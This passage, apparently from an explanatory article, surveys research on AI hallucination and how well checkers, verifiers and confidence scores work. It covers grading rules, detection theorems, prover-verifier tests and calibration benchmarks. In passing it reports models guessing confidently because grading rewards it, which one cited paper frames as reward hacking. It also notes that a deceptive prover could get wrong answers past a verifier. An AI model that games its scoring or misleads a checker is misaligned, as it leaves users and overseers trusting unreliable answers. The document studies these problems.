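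Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how long the learning may take, and a claim priced at 98 cents today may turn out to be false. No program can calculate, for every claim of arithmetic, how long to wait until the price is close to its final value. Such a program could separate all the provable claims from all the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

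A logical inductor's price for a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute settles strictly between zero and one dollar. Some right answers to dosing questions are claims like this, so the inductor would not become certain of them even with unlimited time. An ordinary program computes its prices on any given day, so a checker based on them is still subject to the coin-flip limit.

### Producing an answer and judging one

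These methods attach a confidence to an answer that already exists. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why models produce wrong answers. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked a well-known model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text by assigning probabilities to possible texts. The result is called a base model. Their main idea is that any base model can also be used to judge whether a text is valid, and that a model that does this poorly must also make errors when it generates text.

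Suppose that all plausible texts are either valid or wrong, and write V for the set of valid ones and E for the set of errors. A test of judgement contains valid texts from the training source half the time and randomly chosen errors the other half. To take this test with a language model, count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong judgements (the letters stand for "is it valid") and err for the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

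err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures a mild form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof looks at the two possible mistakes in turn:

- If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
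- If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives them low probabilities. Suppose that they are 30% of all real text and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can fill at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

A birthday missing from the training data shows how tight the bound can be. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

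Many facts appear in the training data exactly once, for example in an obituary. Turing used the share of items seen once to estimate how much had not been seen at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern must be at least roughly the share of those facts seen once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Small corrections lower this bound by about one percentage point with a billion training examples and δ at zero. The argument does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries.

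Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier form of this result for models that neither receive questions nor say "I don't know". "Calibrated" in the title refers to how often a model writes certain texts, so the title is not a warning against calibrated confidence. Training pushes δ towards zero because, if δ were larger, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

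A model that answers "I don't know" for every missing birthday avoids the errors by departing from the training text, so its δ can be large. The same model could report a confidence of 1/365 in each date and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. A model can therefore have calibrated confidence without hallucinating.

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a calculator and a table of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI's article for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. Bastounis and colleagues also propose abstaining, but the dosing questions, unlike a question about a missing birthday, contain everything needed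 to answer them.

### How grading rewards a guess

Developers try to remove such errors in later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models hinders this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model scores highest on average by always guessing.

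Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a mistake costs three points, and guessing pays only for someone who is more than 75% sure. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

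This form of grading also rewards the skill that the expected calibration error misses. Take two of the calibrated systems from the earlier table, and suppose that each answers only when its confidence is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | Always reports 70% | Reports 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 700 points | 700 points |
| 50% | 1 | 400 points | 600 points |
| 75% | 3 | 0 points | 450 points |

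The two systems score the same when mistakes carry no penalty, but the one that can separate its good answers from its bad ones scores higher when mistakes are penalised.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the work in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It keeps the bound and adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four models from 2025. They tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

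When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that result shows that a second attempt helps a little but doesn't test abstention. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, even though they had been told the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

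Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that their scheme does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess". Ravikumar credits the scoring rule to earlier work by Chow, and lists two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that already take abstention into account.

The argument about grading proves what a test-taker should do to get the highest score, but not that models guess for this reason, since a model may also guess because it cannot tell what it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

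## How well AI checkers and confidence scores perform when measured

Tests, rather than proofs about all possible inputs, are needed to show how often a particular AI checker is right on the questions people give it. Most recent tests measure average performance, so few of them bear on the coin-flip limit, even where a score happens to be close to 50%.

### The demonstrations on chatbots

Bastounis and colleagues tried dosing questions on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, two leading chatbots of 2024. Both answered one question correctly and another wrongly. The researchers then suggested a different answer to a problem the chatbots had solved and asked whether it was correct. Both chatbots failed to judge it, and failed again when they also had a correct answer for comparison. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had the same successes and failures on slightly modified questions.

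These demonstrations illustrate the theorem but do not test it. The theorem is that every checker fails on some input, so no result from a few prompts could contradict it. Even if the chatbots had passed every question, they could still have failed on other inputs.

The failures don't confirm the theorem either, because a chatbot can be wrong about a question that a simple program answers correctly. The proof uses an input that contains a copy of the program that fails on it, and Bastounis and colleagues did not have the code of these chatbots. A single wrong reply is also weak evidence about a chatbot's success probability, since a chatbot that is right 90% of the time still fails one run in ten. The companies have since replaced these models, so the results do not describe current systems.

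### What a detector can learn from examples

Another theorem concerns detectors that learn from examples, as many real ones do. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine an endless list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of these worlds is real, but the detector isn't told which.

The detector receives true statements one at a time. An adversary chooses the order but must eventually include every true statement. The detector can also check whether any given statement is among those the model produces. After each new true statement, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if every guess is correct from some point on.

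Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of worlds exactly when an algorithm could learn which world on the list is real. Mathematicians call this learning task language identification, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible for very few lists.

To see the difficulty in a small case, suppose that every statement is a whole number. In world n, only the numbers from 1 to n are true, and in one further world every number is true. The model produces every number, so it hallucinates in every world except that further one.

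The adversary begins by repeating the number 1. The detector must at some point guess that the model hallucinates, because world 1 may be the real one. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the real world is the one in which the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed infinitely often that it does.

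Some lists are easier, such as one from Karbasi and colleagues in which world i contains the multiples of i. A detector appears to exist for this list, and their statement that none does appears to be a slip. The number i is itself one of the examples, so the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far eventually settles at i. The detector can then search the model's output for a number that i does not divide.

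Labelled errors make detection possible for every list of worlds, but only in the limit. The detector receives every statement, true or false, with the right label. It guesses that the model does not hallucinate until it receives a false statement that the model produces, then changes its guess permanently. If the model hallucinates at all, such a statement will eventually appear. However, a guess of "no hallucinations" can never be confirmed as final, and the theorem gives no bound on how many labels the detector will need.

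The detector's examples do not contain enough information to determine which world is real. Karbasi and colleagues place no limit on the detector's computing power, so even an oracle for the halting problem would not help it. By contrast, the text of a dosing question fully determines the right verdict, but no program can work out that verdict in every case.

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for training models on expert feedback that includes labelled mistakes. The result is a reason to collect such mistakes, though developers can label only a finite number of them. The theorem is also about whether a model ever hallucinates, so it does not show how to judge a particular answer.

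### When one model checks another

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, who devised the conference schedule example, also tested a checker that questions a model about its answers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model acts as the prover and another, often smaller, acts as the verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier has at most 12 turns and can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim.

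The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise it withholds the answer, perhaps for a person or a stronger model to examine. Computer scientists call this selective prediction.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, on 198 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. In another version, the verifier had to make at least one challenge before it could accept. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

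| Verifier | Reported, right | Reported, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to accept at once | 128 | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| Must challenge first | 116 | 13 | 42 | 27 |

In the standard version, 84% of the reported answers were right, compared with 52% of the withheld ones, so the verifier's decisions were informative. But the verifier approved 24 of the 46 wrong answers. If withholding an answer counts as judging it wrong, it judged 150 answers correctly, compared with 152 for a checker that approved everything and so caught no errors.

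With the compulsory challenge, the verifier caught 27 of 40 wrong answers but also withheld 42 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the burden of having someone else check a right answer.

A verifier with too little knowledge of a subject can be worse than none. Sedoc and colleagues also tested the pair on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Only 15% of the reported answers were right, compared with 22% of the withheld ones. They suggest that Haiku challenged claims on subjects it had some knowledge of and accepted those it could not evaluate. On 513 questions, a stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, got 59% of its reported answers right, compared with 31% of the rest.

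Even so, 41% of the stronger pair's reported answers were wrong. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which borrows the form of an interactive proof, has no proven limit on the soundness error. They also assume that the prover defends the answer it judges to be right. A prover trying to deceive the verifier might get many more wrong answers accepted.

The errors show that these verifiers are weak, not that all verifiers are limited, since a table of right verdicts would check the 198 fixed questions perfectly. The results therefore have no bearing on the coin-flip limit.

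### An average near one half

Judges are harder to test on questions without an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about research problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

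The test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. The right answer is the proposal that researcher preferred.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. They had to filter the pairs to get agreement this high. Before the discussions, and counting pairs at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

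A judge guessing at random on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Baig and colleagues place Fable 5 narrowly above this range and all the other models within it. The best of many scores is also likely to be lucky. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be more than one in three.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than Fable 5 and among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance.

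These scores measure something different from the coin-flip limit, though the numbers look similar. The limit concerns a checker's lowest success probability on an infinite collection of inputs, whereas a TASTE score is an average. A model could score 50% by always getting 46 pairs right and always getting the other 46 wrong, in which case its success probability would not be one half on any pair.

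Fable 5's results suggest a mixture of this kind. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Reversing its choices on those 18 pairs would have scored nearly 80%.

One cause is a bias that developers may be able to remove. The researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' scores on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and neither this fault nor the bias comes from a limit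 on what programs can compute.

What counts as a right answer is also less clear here than in arithmetic. A model that disagrees with the researcher may have found a strength the researcher missed. In a comment on the forum copy of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the set-up gave too few resources for forming a considered opinion.

Models do better at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how efficiently they did this, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models in this test see the result of each experiment and can adjust, whereas in TASTE they have to predict a researcher's opinion without feedback. The two tests also used different models, so they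 do not show how much of the difference in performance is due to feedback.

### Asking the same judge again

A developer can run a judge several times on the same item and take the majority verdict. The majority is more likely to be right than a single run if the judge's success probability on that item is above one half, and less likely if it is below. With 11 votes, a success probability of 60% rises to about 75%, while one of 40% falls to about 25%.

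The benefit therefore depends on how the judge's errors are spread over the items. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of being right on each of four fifths of the items, and a 20% chance on each of the rest, where some feature of the answer usually misleads it. A single vote is then right 76% of the time across all the items.

| Votes | Right on the easy items | Right on the misleading items | Right overall |
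|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 79.8% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 80.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Almost all the gain comes from the first few votes. After that, the majority is nearly always right on the easy items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. If x is a randomly chosen item and s(x) is the judge's success probability on it, the share of right verdicts approaches

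Pr[ s(x) > 1/2 ] + ½ × Pr[ s(x) = 1/2 ].

Voting can make a fairly good judge much worse. If a judge has a 95% chance of being right on two fifths of the items and a 45% chance on the rest, a single vote is right 65% of the time on average. With enough votes, the majority is right only about 40% of the time. A developer who knows only the average cannot tell whether voting will help.

A panel of different judges has the same weakness if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of the items. The majority is right on about 90% if their errors are independent, but on only 80% if they are all wrong on the same items.

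Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested repeated checks on a single maths problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to solve the problem, then sent a scripted reply insisting on a particular wrong answer. Of the 100 final answers, 62 were wrong. The same model then checked each answer 50 times. On average, it approved right answers 73% of the time and wrong ones 21% of the time.

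Their system runs six checks on an answer and generates a new one if too few of them approve. It continued until it had accepted 1,000 answers, of which 844 were right. The share of wrong answers thus fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. (The paper gives the rule as at least four approvals out of six, but its formula then predicts about 4% wrong answers. At least three approvals gives the 15.5% that it predicted, and also fits the share of answers that the system accepted.)

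More checks should lower the error rate further, but by how much depends on the wrong answers that checkers tend to approve. If all wrong answers were equally likely to be approved, each tenfold reduction in errors would cost an extra 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. When Watts and Sokol allowed for the different approval rates in their sample, the figure rose to 9.9, because the wrong answers approved most often make up a growing share of the remaining errors as checks are added.

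Extrapolating from at most 100 sampled answers to one problem, Watts and Sokol calculate that the system could reach one error in a trillion at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. They prove that the error rate can fall towards zero if some right answer has a higher approval rate than every wrong answer, but note that nobody can be sure this condition holds when there are so many possible answers. One rare wrong answer that checkers usually approve would keep the error rate above some minimum.

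Repeated checks can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the approval rates for both are on the same side of 50%. If checkers approve right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, a majority vote will usually accept both, but a rule that requires 75% approval will separate them, given enough checks. To choose such a rule, the developer has to know the approval rates, and the rates must stay the same on new questions.

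Voting can also be used on the answers themselves, by having a model answer the same question several times, a method known as self-consistency. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 answer each science question eight times and accepted an answer only if all eight runs agreed. The runs agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the accepted answers were right. The verifier with the compulsory challenge did slightly worse, accepting answers to 65% of the questions, of which 89.9% were right, but it needed about six model calls per question instead of eight.

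The two methods made partly different mistakes. All eight runs agreed on twelve wrong answers, and the verifier withheld an answer on eight of those questions. Reporting only answers that passed both checks covered 107 questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right. Combining different kinds of check can therefore remove errors that repeating one kind would miss, though about four wrong answers still passed both.

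### Stated confidence against accuracy

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models, using 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

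The best models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each with a Brier score of 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, but a single person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

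Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had reported 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was lower, at 0.103, which shows that its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models were too cautious, reporting about 25% confidence but guessing right more often.

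Results for later models vary widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a September test of AI agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence scores fell between 90% and 100%, so they gave users little help in spotting wrong answers. Fable 5's scores varied more. It was close to calibrated in the simpler version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

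On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of how six leading models judge an author's age. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to being right or associated with being wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confidence score mainly reflected which model had produced it.

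Training is one likely cause of overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites 2026 work by Xie and colleagues, in which models trained to imitate examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while those trained with rewards became overconfident. Rewarding only right answers does not train a model to report its uncertainty.

A developer can change this by making the reward depend on the confidence as well. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c. Its expected Brier score is

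p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest when c equals p. If p is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. A model trained to minimise this score would therefore do best by reporting the true probability, if it could estimate it.

A model's chance of being right is hardest to estimate on questions unlike any it has met before. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), using unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model worked on these for about three weeks, with web search and several copies running in parallel.

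It solved nine of them, with proofs or counterexamples in the proof assistant Lean. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but the probabilities it gave implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
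| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The expected calibration error was 51 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by reporting 50% for every problem. Its stated chances were still useful for telling solved problems from unsolved ones. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) with a stated chance of at least 75%, compared with 7% of the others.

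Khaitan and colleagues point out that they have no data on problems to which the model would have given less than 50%. This selection may also exaggerate the overconfidence, because a list of problems with high estimates will contain many whose estimates are too high. The figures describe the model's chance of finding a proof, not its confidence in a proof it has written. Lean checked the finished proofs, so nobody had to rely on the model's confidence to know whether they were valid, though the Lean proofs for a few of the problems assume some geometric facts.

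A developer can correct confidence scores without changing the model. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions conformal prediction and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant that works best on questions with known answers. If the model is overconfident, the constant is above 1, which moves the probabilities closer together.

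Both corrections work only when new questions resemble the ones used to set them. The same paper cites evidence that models judge their own answers less reliably on unfamiliar data. Using the conjecture results to replace 82.5% with 37.5% would give a better estimate for similar problems in geometric analysis, but that estimate would be based on only eight cases. The developer would have to measure again for problems in another field or for a newer model.
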